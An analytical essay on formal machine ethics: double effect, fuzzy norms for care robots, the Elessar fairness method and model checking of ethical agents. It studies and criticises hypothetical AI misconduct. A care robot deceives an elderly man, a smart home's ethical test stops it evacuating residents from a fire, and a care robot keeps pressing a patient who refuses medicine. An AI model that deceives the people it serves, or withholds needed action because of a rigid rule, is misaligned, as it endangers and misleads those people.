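1. The action is not bad in itself: u(a) ≥ 0.
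2. It intends nothing bad: u(c) ≥ 0 for every intended consequence c.
3. It intends something good: u(c) > 0 for at least one intended consequence c.
4. Nothing bad is a means to something good: there is no x ⇝ y with u(x) < 0 and u(y) > 0.
5. The utilities of all the consequences add up to more than 0.

Lindner and colleagues try this on a care robot that lies to get the elderly Mr Smith to exercise, telling him that it will end up in the junkyard if he doesn't. His false belief (−1) motivates him to exercise, which makes him healthy (+5). A utilitarian robot may lie because the total is positive, but the principle of double effect forbids it. The false belief is a bad means to a good end, since he would not have become healthy without it. In the trolley problem, the principle permits diverting the trolley because the death on the side track does nothing to save the other five.

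The but-for test gives a stranger result for an overloaded boat. If the crew throw the biggest passenger into the sea, the other three people survive; otherwise the boat sinks and all four drown. The passenger dies either way, so by this test throwing him overboard does not cause his death, and double effect permits it. Many people would accept that verdict, but few would agree that throwing him overboard doesn't cause his death. Lindner and colleagues mention more elaborate definitions of causation but set them aside as irrelevant to their purposes.

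The model also considers only what the agent can do in one step. Lindner, Mattmueller and Nebel (2019) extended such judgements to whole plans.

### The smart home that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a home that was supposed to get its residents out of a fire at night. It can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. The mechanisms are common sense:

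- lights on := the home turns on the lights
- people can see := lights on, or daylight
- people leave := evacuation attempt, and people can see
- people are safe := people leave, or there is no danger in the house

The printed example omits how a fire creates danger, but Dennis's slides include it. Having the lights on has a utility of −1, because they use electricity, and people being safe has a utility of +10. The intended result of turning on the lights is that they are on, and the intended result of attempting an evacuation is that people leave.

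The home did not evacuate, which Dennis and Fisher attribute to condition 4. With the lights off, people could not see to leave and so would not be safe. The lights therefore count as a bad means to a good end, like the robot's lie. To fix this, they now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further effect of the lights being on. The value of −1 then applies to the electricity use, which plays no part in the escape.

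The table below tests their diagnosis and this repair. It treats "turn on the lights and attempt an evacuation" as one action, counts whatever is intended in either part as intended in the whole, and assumes a utility of 0 wherever the example doesn't give one.

| Condition | As printed | With electricity as a separate effect | With safety also intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Action not bad in itself | Pass (0) | Pass (0) | Pass (0) |
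| 2. Nothing bad intended | Fail (lights on, −1) | Pass (both effects 0) | Pass |
| 3. Something good intended | Fail (−1 and 0) | Fail (0 and 0) | Pass (+10) |
| 4. No bad means to a good end | Fail (lights on ⇝ safe) | Pass | Pass |
| 5. Positive total | Pass (+9) | Pass (+9) | Pass (+9) |

The printed example fails three conditions, and the repair fixes two of them. Condition 3 still fails because the example doesn't list safety, the only consequence with a positive utility, among the consequences the home intends. For the same reason, the home in the printed example would not evacuate even at noon, when it doesn't need the lights. Adding safety to the intended consequences fixes this.

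Like Lindner and colleagues, Dennis and Fisher describe condition 2 as "greater than or equal to zero", but their formula uses a strict ">". Under the strict version, even the fully repaired home would do nothing, because people leaving has a utility of 0.

An earlier version of the home, in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* by Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, avoids both problems. It already treats electricity consumption as a separate consequence, and the program derives each action's goals by checking which of the home's general goals, such as safety, the action would bring about. They added this step because users found it difficult to specify the goals of every action. But their case study used utilitarian and Kantian reasoning, so it did not apply double effect. The agent also does nothing when it finds no permissible action, so a strict ethical test can leave people in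 a burning house.

This repair would also permit the lie. If Mr Smith's false belief has a utility of 0, and "Mr Smith has been deceived" is added as a further effect with a utility of −1, the bad thing is no longer a means to his health, and the robot may lie to him. A modeller can get round condition 4 in almost any case by moving the negative utility from the means to a further effect. It might be better to keep negative utilities for real wrongs, since few moralists would call a lit hallway an evil. But then somebody has to decide what counts as a wrong, and the formula is no longer enough on its own.

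### Why approval is not enough

Dennis and Fisher use this example to show that an explicit ethical model still needs verification after stakeholders have approved its stated values and priorities. They are arguing against the common claim that such approval makes the system correct by construction. Every line of the smart home's model looks harmless, so a householder could read it in plain English and approve it without noticing that, together with condition 4, it rules out escape at night. The developers missed this too, although they had implemented the principle themselves.

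The other failures in the table strengthen their case, because even their paper explaining what went wrong identifies only one of the three failing conditions. Dennis's slides on the same example mention a different one, the ban on intending bad consequences.

More careful consultation would probably not have helped, because the model already represented the householder's values correctly, giving safety ten times the weight of electricity. The mistake came from how the numbers interacted with the theory. Dennis and Fisher add that thorough consultation is not always possible, because some systems will keep learning their users' values after deployment.

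Asking stakeholders is still useful, because they can judge behaviour much more easily than they can judge a model. Anyone can say whether a house should be evacuated in a fire at night. Dennis and Fisher therefore propose checking such systems against scenarios with a clear right answer. One way to do this is model checking, which examines every possible execution of a system or of a model of it. These checks catch only the faults that someone thinks to look for.

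### Judging other agents

An agent deciding whether to cooperate with another agent or punish it must judge that agent's behaviour as well as its own. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, designed one procedure for both. It separates a *theory of the good*, the values and moral rules that determine whether an act is moral, from a *theory of the right*, the principles for deciding what to do when morals, desires and abilities conflict. The agent works out which actions it wants to perform, which it can perform and which are moral. It then applies its ethical principles in order of preference.

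In an example adapted from Benjamin Constant's objection to Kant, A is hiding in B's house from C, who wants to kill A and threatens to kill B too if B doesn't cooperate. B believes in preventing murder and in not lying, and would like to avoid trouble with C. B's principles, from most to least preferred, are double effect, avoiding anything a moral rule forbids, and doing anything that a moral rule or a desire supports.

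| B's options | Double effect | Not forbidden | Has some support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell C the truth | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lie | No | No | Yes |
| Refuse to answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

B refuses to answer. Telling the truth and refusing tie on B's most preferred principle, and the next principle favours refusing. But telling the truth does not seem to satisfy double effect, which requires a proportionately serious reason for allowing a harm. B would be sacrificing A's life to avoid a disturbance, or at best to save B's own life. Cointe and colleagues treat the principles as given functions here and do not calculate the entries, so the table shows how B combines verdicts but not whether they are right.

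To judge another agent, an agent runs the same procedure on the other's situation, using its own beliefs and principles or the other's. Cointe and colleagues give the example of Robin Hood, who believes that Paul is the only poor person around and concludes that he should give to Paul. Little John gives to Peter instead. In a *blind* judgement, Robin uses only his own beliefs and principles and finds Little John unethical. In a *partially informed* judgement, he uses Little John's beliefs that Peter is poor and Paul is rich, and finds him ethical. A *fully informed* judgement also uses Little John's desires, moral rules and principles.

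This distinguishes bad values from mistaken beliefs. But the more a judge relies on the judged agent's own beliefs and values, the less it can condemn. A fully informed judgement tests only whether an agent has followed its own principles, so an agent that consistently follows bad principles passes. The blind judgement, as programmed, is too strict. It labels any act unethical unless it matches what the judge considers best, so it would have judged Little John unethical even if he had simply waited.

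Borrowing also requires knowledge of what others believe, and Cointe and colleagues do not specify how agents would get it. An agent facing punishment would have a reason to misreport its beliefs. In the later paper *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, agents use the judgements to gradually assess how ethically others behave, and they take this into account when cooperating. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier have also applied the procedure to agents that trade financial assets according to their stakeholders' values.

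### Degrees instead of yes and no

Cointe and colleagues say one limit of their model is that an act is either right or not, with no degrees in between. Fuzzy logic could address this, because it lets a statement be true to any degree between 0 and 1.

*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) applies fuzzy logic to a SLEEC rule, the format for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements. When a user asks a care robot to open the curtains, the robot should do so if she is dressed. If she is not, it should refuse unless she is highly distressed. Neither "dressed" nor "highly distressed" has a sharp boundary.

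For clothing, the user scores types of garment and sets a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, a shirt (0.4) and trousers (0.5) together count as dressed, while a sock and a hat do not. For distress, the robot takes her age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature, and works out how far each reading counts as low, medium or high (or, for age, as young, middle-aged or old). Each fuzzy rule i links one combination of these to a distress level Dᵢ of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The rule's weight wᵢ is the degree to which its least satisfied condition holds. The overall score is the weighted average

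D* = Σ wᵢDᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

In the example the score is 0.635. The threshold is 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains on an undressed user.

Assadi and Inverardi chose a threshold of 0.6 because, on their account, high distress dominates above that point, but their formula suggests that if only "medium" and "high" rules apply, the high rules outweigh the medium ones only above 0.65. At a score of 0.635, the medium rules carry 55% of the weight, so a threshold of 0.65 would have kept the curtains shut.

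Using degrees gives vague words an explicit meaning, which a user can inspect and adjust to her own idea of being dressed. Degrees can also separate slight from severe distress, a distinction an ethical policy cannot make for harm. But the robot's final act is still all or nothing. The rule's moral judgement, that high distress overrides privacy, is in the "unless" clause and is as absolute as before. Only the measurement of distress is fuzzy, and a raised heart rate can have causes other than distress.

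*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) uses fuzzy rules for a care robot whose patient refuses her medicine. The robot estimates the risk to her health from the severity of her illness and her mental condition, then uses that estimate to decide whether to accept the refusal, try again later or try again at once. Each rule has a certainty factor, and its conclusion's degree of truth is that of its least true condition multiplied by this factor. If "severe illness" is true to degree 0.9 and "poor mental condition" to degree 0.8, a rule with a certainty factor of 0.9 gives "high risk" a degree of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

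They represented the rules as a Petri net, a graph that lets a program trace which rules trigger which, and found no missing links, contradictions, loops or duplicates. They then compared the rules with a reference model of the kind domain experts would supply, and found that the robot's rules left out an ethically important factor, the long-term consequences of missing the medicine.

After they added it, the model passed one of two tests. In the other, the reference required "try again later" to score above 0.7, but they calculated 0.64. They left out the last rule's certainty factor of 0.8, which would lower the score to 0.51. No patient's case could have passed this test under their formula, because two rules in a row with certainty 0.8 give at most 0.64, even if every fact about her is completely certain. The formula gives a longer chain of reasoning a lower score just for its length,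 which has nothing to do with ethics.

The degrees also do not settle the dilemma Dyoub and Lisi describe between a competent patient's autonomy and her health. The inputs measure only risk, so the robot presses her harder as the risk rises, however firm or well-considered her refusal is.

Fuzzy rules also make a model harder for stakeholders to approve. For the curtain robot, four readings with three levels each give 81 combinations, and each combination needs its own conclusion about distress. Assadi and Inverardi put the upper limit at 243 rules, counting the three possible conclusions as well. Even the smart home model, with four published mechanisms and two utilities, had a fault that its own developers missed.

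## How one agent decides for several people

Frank, a student, is in Times Square with his uncle Harold. His phone can share their location with everyone, which Frank would enjoy, or only with his mother Grace, which would suit Harold, who values his privacy. Neither option is plainly wrong, so a rule that only separates right acts from wrong ones cannot choose between them. *Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020) presents an agent that calculates which option to choose, and describes its choices as fair in the sense of Rawls's maximin principle. To test that description, we first need to write the ethical postures as formulas.

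### The postures as formulas

Let Uᵢ be how well person i fares under an option. The three systemic postures are then:

- utilitarian: maximise Σ Uᵢ
- maximin: maximise the smallest Uᵢ
- egalitarian: minimise the largest Uᵢ minus the smallest Uᵢ

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) gives an example in which all three disagree. Two people share three goods. The first values them at 45, 20 and 35, and the second at 35, 40 and 25.

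| Posture | First person gets | Second person gets | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Goods 1 and 3 | Good 2 | 80 and 40 |
| Maximin | Good 1 | Goods 2 and 3 | 45 and 65 |
| Egalitarian | Good 3 | Good 1 | 35 and 35 |

The egalitarian division throws away good 2, which both people want, and leaves both worse off than the maximin division does. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) points out that the other two formulas also have weaknesses. The sum is the same whether half the people have a welfare of 1 and half have 0, or everybody has 0.5. The minimum is 0 if even one person has 0, however the others fare. Choosing any such formula takes a value judgement, as *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) notes.

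Language models do not apply one principle of fairness consistently. Hosseini and Khanna asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two other models of that generation for the fairest way to divide goods in cases that earlier researchers had given people. People often chose the most equal division, which the models rarely proposed. But when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose from a list of divisions, they consistently preferred the equal one.

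### Inequity aversion and guilt

These formulas take the view of an outsider. The economists Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, described instead how unequal outcomes look to one of the people involved. If x₁ to xₙ are the payoffs of n people, person i's utility is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ/(n−1) × Σⱼ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ/(n−1) × Σⱼ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

The α term represents how much a person dislikes having less than others, and the β term represents how much he dislikes having more. Someone with a β of 0.5 who is ahead of another person doesn't mind whether he keeps a dollar or gives it to her. With a β of 1, he would be willing to throw away a dollar just to reduce his lead. Fehr and Schmidt consider this implausible, so they require β to be at least 0 and less than 1. They also assume that β is no larger than α, because people generally mind being behind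 more than being ahead. The formula does not include inequality between two other people.

Murukannaiah and colleagues propose inequity aversion as an individual posture and link it to guilt. On their account, an agent that acts against a principal's value preferences accumulates guilt on its user's behalf. The guilt depends on whether the agent was following a norm or breaking one, and an agent that expects guilt may refrain from the act. Only the β term resembles guilt, since α measures something closer to envy. The formula also doesn't represent norms, so a programmer would have to add a way to distinguish disappointing a principal by following a norm from doing so by breaking one.

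Without that addition, guilt can have surprisingly little effect. When a casual call comes in the library, ringing gives the callee and the caller 0.5 each and the neighbour −1, while silence gives them 0, −0.5 and 1. For the callee, ringing is worth 0.5 − 0.75β and silence is worth −0.5α − 0.25β. Ringing is better unless β exceeds 1 + α, which the limits on β rule out. Silence would lose the callee his own gain and leave him worse off than the neighbour, so his inequity-averse agent rings, as a selfish one would.

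### Elessar step by step

Elessar adapts VIKOR, which *Compromise solution by MCDM methods* (Opricovic and Tzeng, 2004) presents as a method for choosing between alternatives that score well on some criteria and badly on others. In Elessar, each criterion is one value held by one person, so Frank's privacy and Harold's privacy are two criteria.

1. For each value v and action a, estimate a utility f(v, a), the extent to which the action promotes the value. This estimate already reflects how well the action complies with norms and what sanctions it might attract.
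2. Find the highest utility f*(v) and the lowest utility f⁻(v) that any action offers on that value.
3. Calculate the loss on each value, using a weight w(v) for how much the person cares about it: w(v) × (f*(v) − f(v, a)) ÷ (f*(v) − f⁻(v)). If all actions are equally good for the value, the loss is 0.
4. Add up the losses to get S(a), and take the largest single loss as R(a).
5. Combine the two into a compromise score, where S* and R* are the lowest figures for any action and S⁻ and R⁻ the highest:

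Q(a) = k × (S(a) − S*) ÷ (S⁻ − S*) + (1 − k) × (R(a) − R*) ÷ (R⁻ − R*)

6. Choose the action with the lowest Q if it beats the runner-up by a threshold h, or if it is also best on both S and R. Otherwise, choose any action whose Q is within h of the lowest.

The weight k runs from 0, where only the largest loss matters, to 1, where only the total loss matters. Opricovic and Tzeng compare a high k to majority rule, a k of about 0.5 to consensus, and a low k to a veto. Here is the calculation for Times Square.

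| Value (weight) | Share with all | Share with common friends | Share with Grace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank's pleasure (2) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Frank's privacy (1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Frank's recognition (2) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Frank's security (1) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Harold's pleasure (1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harold's privacy (4) | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Harold's recognition (1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harold's security (1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
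| **S** (total loss) | 4.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| **R** (largest loss) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| **Q** at k = 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

If the agent shares with everyone, Frank loses 0.5 in security and Harold loses the full 4 in privacy, so S is 4.5 and R is 4. If it shares only with Grace, Frank loses 2 in pleasure, 2 in recognition and 1 in security, so S rises to 5 but R falls to 2. The agent chooses to share only with Grace.

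That choice depends on k. Here Q is 1 − k for sharing with everyone and k ÷ 3 for sharing with Grace. The two are equal at k = 0.75, and above that the agent shares with everyone.

The choice also depends on which other actions are on the list. Sharing with common friends has the worst possible Q, 1, whatever k is, but deleting it can still change the result. Q for sharing with Grace becomes k, and the two remaining actions tie at k = 0.5. Opricovic and Tzeng acknowledge that their rankings hold only for a given set of alternatives. Their version would not pick a single winner in the original example either. It requires a lead of 0.5 when there are three alternatives, and Grace leads by 0.33, so it would propose both "Grace" and "all" as compromises. In Elessar, the threshold depends on the user's attitude to risk.

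### Is the method Rawlsian?

R is the largest loss on any single value, although Ajmeri and colleagues call it the "worst-case individual regret" and say that minimising it makes the outcome fair. If a person loses on several values at once, R can understate their total loss. When only Grace knows, Frank loses 5 in total, but R is only 2 because his loss is spread over three values. Harold's loss of 4 falls on one value, so R includes all of it. If R were the largest total loss of any person, it would be 4 for each of the wider options and 5 when only Grace knows. Sharing with everyone would then have the lowest Q for every k above 0.

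Regret also differs from maximin, which concerns how well off people end up rather than how much they miss out on. The next table gives the weighted sum of each person's utilities. Ajmeri and colleagues do not give these totals for Times Square, but they calculate people's experience the same way in their simulation.

| | Share with all | Share with common friends | Share with Grace |
|---|---|---|---|
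| Frank | 5.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Harold | 1.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Sum | 6.5 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Worst-off person | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Gap | 3.5 | 2.0 | 7.0 |

Maximin rules out sharing with Grace alone, because that leaves Frank with 0.5. It ranks the other two actions equally, and breaking the tie by how well the better-off person does selects sharing with everyone. An egalitarian agent would share with common friends. Only the utilitarian sum favours sharing with Grace alone. The method recommends this action as fair, although it leaves the worst-off person worse off than either alternative would.

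The other half of the score, S, doesn't match its description either. Ajmeri and colleagues say that minimising S maximises society's total utility, yet S is lowest for sharing with everyone, which has a lower total utility than sharing with Grace. This happens because the division in step 3 reduces Harold's weighted privacy loss from 6 (1.5 units times a weight of 4) to 4. In this example, S selects the maximin choice and R selects the utilitarian one.

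R protects the value that somebody weights most heavily, so a person who cares a great deal about one thing gets something close to a veto over actions that sacrifice it. That may well be worth having, and many people will feel that Frank's phone should not disclose anything about Harold. But their reason is probably that Harold has prohibited Frank from publishing his location, which has nothing to do with who is worst off. Elessar accounts for the prohibition only through the utilities in step 1, where other utilities can outweigh it.

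### What the simulation found

Ajmeri and colleagues tested the method on data from 58 university students, about four in five of them men. The students said whether they would share their location with everyone, friends, companions or nobody in situations such as studying in a library, hiking at night or visiting a bar with a fake ID. One respondent, for example, wanted to tell nobody about being at a conference with co-workers. This respondent's privacy utility was 1 if the agent told nobody and 0.5 if it told companions.

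A simulated society of 580 agents, ten for each respondent, then moved at random between eight such places for 2,000 steps. The simulation compared Elessar with three simpler strategies. One followed only the phone owner's preferences, a "conservative" one chose the most restrictive policy that the users' preferences supported, and the third chose the most common policy. In the table, fairness is 1 divided by the gap between the best-off and worst-off users over a period, so a higher figure means more equality.

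| Strategy | Average experience | Worst individual experience | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elessar | 1.305 | −0.568 | 0.279 |
| Owner only | 1.226 | −1.138 | 0.247 |
| Conservative | 1.065 | −1.554 | 0.218 |
| Majority | 1.276 | −1.154 | 0.241 |

Elessar did best on all three measures. The conservative strategy did worst, presumably because people sometimes want others to know where they are, as in a hurricane (another of the eight places).

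The simulation also covered societies dominated by one attitude to privacy. Where most people were casual about it, majority choice gave a slightly higher average experience than Elessar (1.387 against 1.383), though Elessar's worst individual experience was still better (−0.667 against −0.921). The paper's closing discussion attributes this result to the privacy-cautious society and calls majority choice the least fair strategy there. Both statements contradict the paper's results, in which the conservative strategy is the least fair in every society.

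These figures measure people and not single values, so they are evidence that Elessar tends to treat the worst-off person better than the three alternatives do. They don't show that it does so better than maximin would. An agent that chose the policy with the highest minimum utility in each encounter could not score lower than Elessar on worst individual experience, because that is the quantity it would maximise. Ajmeri and colleagues did not include such an agent, or a true utilitarian one. They say that majority choice corresponds to maximising utility, but Elessar beat it on average utility in three of the four societies, which could not happen if majority choice maximised the total. With both agents in the comparison, we could see how much average welfare Elessar gives up for the worst-off, and how much more maximin would give up.

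### Comparing utilities between people

All of this assumes that one point of Harold's utility is worth the same as one of Frank's. If Harold uses bigger numbers than Frank for the same strength of feeling, each of his points is worth only a fraction c of one of Frank's. Then c must be above 0.75 for the sum to favour telling Grace, and above one third for maximin to favour telling everyone. We could not find c by observing what the two men choose for themselves.

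Elessar has users rate their values on a fixed scale, which limits the numbers' range but does not make them comparable between users. In the example, Harold's weights add up to 7 and Frank's to 6. If we shrink Harold's to add up to 6 too, the agent still tells only Grace at k = 0.5, but it switches to telling everyone at k = 0.58 instead of 0.75.

The division in step 3 puts every value on a scale from best to worst. Opricovic and Tzeng use it so that a ranking does not depend on whether someone measured a length in metres or kilometres. When applied to people's values, it also removes information about how much is at stake. If the most private option improved Harold's privacy by 0.01 instead of 1.5, every figure for S, R and Q in the table would stay the same, and Frank would give up his evening's pleasure for a difference that Harold would hardly notice. A designer could lower Harold's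 weight in such cases, but the weight would then have to change with every new set of options and would no longer express what he values.

The scores in step 1 are equally open to question. The example scores Frank's security lower when only his mother knows where he is (0) than when the whole world does (0.5). If telling only Grace scored 1.0 for security, as telling common friends does, that option would win for every value of k.

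### Considerate agents and those who exploit them

A user who knows how the agent works can also misstate his preferences. If Frank claims a weight of 5 for pleasure instead of 2, telling everyone becomes the best option on both S and R, so the agent tells everyone whatever k is. Harold could then raise his own weight, and the agent would favour whoever exaggerated more.

Ajmeri and colleagues accept that unethical agents may exploit ethical ones, call this partly unavoidable, and suggest sanctions and guilt as remedies. Research on inequity aversion gives reason to doubt that guilt would be enough. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), learning agents that disliked being ahead of others sustained cooperation only when there were enough of them. Even a few agents that disliked being behind could sustain it, because they punished defectors. Fehr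 and Schmidt had similarly found in theory that, under certain conditions, a single selfish player can lead everyone else to contribute nothing to a common fund, however much the others care about equity. Guilt restrains only those who feel it, so an agent that needs protection from exploiters could benefit from some dislike of being behind, which the α term measures.

At least one language model seems to have the less protective combination. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimated α at 0.454 and β at 0.542 for the model Gemma, whereas in humans α is usually the larger. Gemma shared generously and, when another player proposed a split of some money, accepted any positive offer. By Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a player with that α would refuse anything below about 24% of the money, so the estimate of α may be too high.

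Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated what exploitation does to a whole population. They instructed three language models to write both selfish and group-minded strategies for games in which each player gains by taking advantage of the group. In a population of 512 simulated users, those who earned less tended to copy the model and attitude of those who earned more. When they played in groups of 64, users with group-minded agents ended up as 9% to 19% of the population, depending on the game, and welfare fell to between 4% and 23% of the range from the worst possible result to the best. In groups of four, group-minded agents kept a larger share of the population in two of the three games, and welfare reached 57% to 91%. The players were anonymous and could not communicate, so they could not single out and punish an exploiter.

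Fear of exploitation can prevent cooperation even when nobody intends harm. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, analyses a one-off prisoner's dilemma between players who care about each other's payoffs but don't know how much the other cares. When the fear of being exploited outweighs the temptation to exploit, the same two players with the same payoffs may both cooperate or both defect, depending on what each expects. Cooperation can break down if players have enough doubt about their judgement of each other, even if that judgement is correct.

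A different objection is that an agent should not weigh everyone's preferences. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that an agent sent to deal with other people must stay loyal to the principal it represents, for example when it disputes a phone bill or negotiates with a supplier. An agent that gave the phone company's wishes the same weight as its user's would represent the user poorly. Frank's case is different because he is not negotiating with Harold. Frank's location reveals Harold's, and a norm supports Harold. It seems reasonable for an agent to weigh the preferences of people who have such a claim on its user and to bargain with the rest, but Elessar's formula does not draw this distinction and counts exactly the people whose values the designer enters.

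One approach is to separate the weighing of users' interests from the rules about who may overrule whom. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant with several users as maximising Σ wᵢUᵢ, the weighted sum of their utilities, but only over the actions that an explicit policy allows. The policy can state whose instructions take precedence and who may see which information. They tested 26 language models on cases where such a policy determined the right answer, such as a chief executive and an engineer giving incompatible orders. Most models carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86% to 62%, and GLM-5.3, the best model overall, from 94.2% to 91.2%. Yang and colleagues stress that they ranked users by seniority only for the test and do not recommend it. They leave the harder problem of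 how to set the weights when no policy does to future work. A policy would settle at least part of Frank's case. If his agent treated Harold's prohibition as a limit on what it may do, it would discard "share with all" before comparing utilities, and Frank could not bring that option back by exaggerating how much he would enjoy it.

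## Proving that an agent follows its ethical rules

If Frank's agent is supposed to discard every option that Harold has prohibited, Harold will want to know that it always does. An agent can pass a hundred tests and still make a mistake in the next situation. Formal verification aims to cover every case by proving that a program, or a model of it, has a property stated in logic. Researchers who verify ethical agents have mostly used a form called model checking.

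### Model checking on four states

Suppose a phone agent in a library can be in four states.

| State | What is true | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No call | 1, 2 |
| 2 | Urgent call waiting | 3, 4 |
| 3 | Phone ringing | 1 |
| 4 | Urgent call waiting, agent checking how quiet the room is | 2 |

The library's director wants the phone to ring eventually whenever an urgent call is waiting. In temporal logic, this is

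□(urgent → ◇ring)

where □ means "at every moment from now on", ◇ means "now or at some later moment" and → means "if … then".

The phone may run forever, so there are infinitely many possible runs, but there are only four states. A run in which the phone never rings must therefore eventually repeat a state. A model checker follows every possible step, records the states it has visited and looks for a loop that breaks the property. Here it finds the counterexample 1, 2, 4, 2, 4 and so on, in which the agent keeps checking the room while the call goes unanswered. A short test could easily miss this loop, because the agent would only seem slow. If the programmer changes the table so that state 4 leads to state 3, the loop disappears and the property holds in every run.

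### Checking the agent's own program

A hand-drawn state graph may differ from the program it describes. Program model checking avoids this risk by running the program itself. Java Pathfinder is a modified version of the software that runs Java programs. It marks each point where a run could have gone differently, then goes back and tries the alternatives. Checking a program this way is usually much slower than checking a model.

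In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2014), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues apply the technique to BDI agents with a framework called MCAPL (Model-Checking Agent Programming Languages). One part of MCAPL helps developers write interpreters for BDI languages in Java. The other, AJPF, is a version of Java Pathfinder adapted to those interpreters. A user supplies the agent's program, a property to check and a *verification environment*, a small program that stands in for the rest of the world. Properties can refer to the agent's beliefs (B), goals (G), intentions (I) and actions (A), and to what is perceptible in the environment (P).

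Dennis illustrates the search with a vehicle that has two rules: stop if you believe there is an obstacle, and follow a path if you believe there is one. There may be an obstacle, a path, both or neither, so whenever the agent looks at the world, the environment returns one of four perceptions. The agent then runs until it finishes or enters a state the checker has already reached, and the checker goes back to the agent's last look and supplies a different perception.

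The property to check is that an agent which believes there is an obstacle will try to stop. Suppose the programmer lists the path rule first and the interpreter carries out the first rule that applies. A counterexample is a run in which the environment reports both an obstacle and a path every time the agent looks. The agent forms both beliefs, picks the path rule each time and never stops. The programmer can see from this run which perception and which rule caused the failure.

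A proof of this kind is about what the agent believes and chooses, not what happens in the world. The checker shows that the agent never believes something bad is happening, rather than that nothing bad ever happens (□¬bad). The result holds however the world behaves, because the search covers every combination of perceptions. But an agent whose sensor misses an obstacle can drive into it without violating the property.

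To draw conclusions about the world, the user has to add assumptions. In one example from Dennis and colleagues, a robot searches a grid of nine squares for an earthquake survivor. They used AJPF to prove that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. To prove that the robot will find the survivor, they had to assume that its sensors and motors work and that the survivor stays put. Without that last assumption the proof fails, since the robot and the survivor could keep missing each other.

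### The aircraft and its least bad option

The unmanned aircraft with a ranked ethical policy may have only bad plans to choose from, so it would be pointless to require that it never violate a principle. The useful requirement is that it never pass over a better plan. If q ≻ p means that plan q is more ethical than plan p under the policy, the "least bad option" property is

□(B selected(p) ∧ B available(q) → ¬(q ≻ p))

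for every pair of plans p and q. In their 2016 paper, Dennis and colleagues report proving that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". Dennis lists three ways in which they made the search branch.

| What stayed fixed | What varied | What they checked |
|---|---|---|
| The policy, with unnamed plans | Which principles each plan violated | The aircraft picks the least unethical plan |
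| The plans and their consequences | Which plans were available | It lands on a road only if it has no field to land in |
| The plans and their consequences | Whether each plan succeeded | It picks the least unethical plan |

The 2013 precursor gives figures for a check of the last type. Another aircraft is heading straight for the unmanned one, which turns right as the rules of the air require, but the other aircraft keeps coming. The remaining plans may violate four concerns: obeying the turn-right rule (φ₁, rank 2), obeying the 500-foot rule on low flying (φ₂, rank 2), not hitting objects on the ground (φ₃, rank 3) and not hitting an aircraft (φ₄, rank 4). Turning left violates φ₁, returning to base risks violating φ₄, and an emergency landing risks violating φ₂, φ₃ and φ₄.

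Dennis and colleagues let the intruder appear or vanish at any moment and let each plan succeed or fail. They then checked one property for each concern. The one for hitting objects on the ground is

□(B concern(φ₃) → B others_violate(φ₃, φ₄))

The property means that if the chosen plan risks hitting something on the ground, every untried plan violates φ₃ or φ₄. Checking each property took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states.

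These four properties are weaker than the general one. Suppose that turning left has failed and the agent chooses the emergency landing before trying to return to base. The landing is worse, because it violates φ₄ and two other concerns. But returning to base also violates φ₄, which appears in every list that the properties require, so the agent passes all four checks. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of the same type can establish that the agent always takes the most ethical option, but a reader who sees only that the four checks succeeded would not know that more were needed.

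### Asimov's laws as a test code

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), Bremner, Dennis and colleagues checked a program that governs a physical robot. They used Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics as its ethical code. The robot must protect humans from harm, obey humans unless that conflicts with the first law, and protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. They chose these laws because they are simple and well known, but did not recommend them as an ethics for machines.

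In the experiments, one small humanoid robot played a human and walked towards a dangerous object. The other robot had an "ethical layer" that simulated each task it might carry out next. If every task would leave the human too close to danger, a planner added three points at which the robot could step into the human's path. The governor then compared the tasks two at a time:

1. Prefer the task that keeps the human further from danger.
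2. If the tasks tie on that, prefer the one that brings the robot closer to the objective a human has given it.
3. If they still tie, prefer the one that keeps the robot further from danger.
4. If they tie on everything, prefer less walking when the human is close to danger, and otherwise a longer wait at the meeting point.

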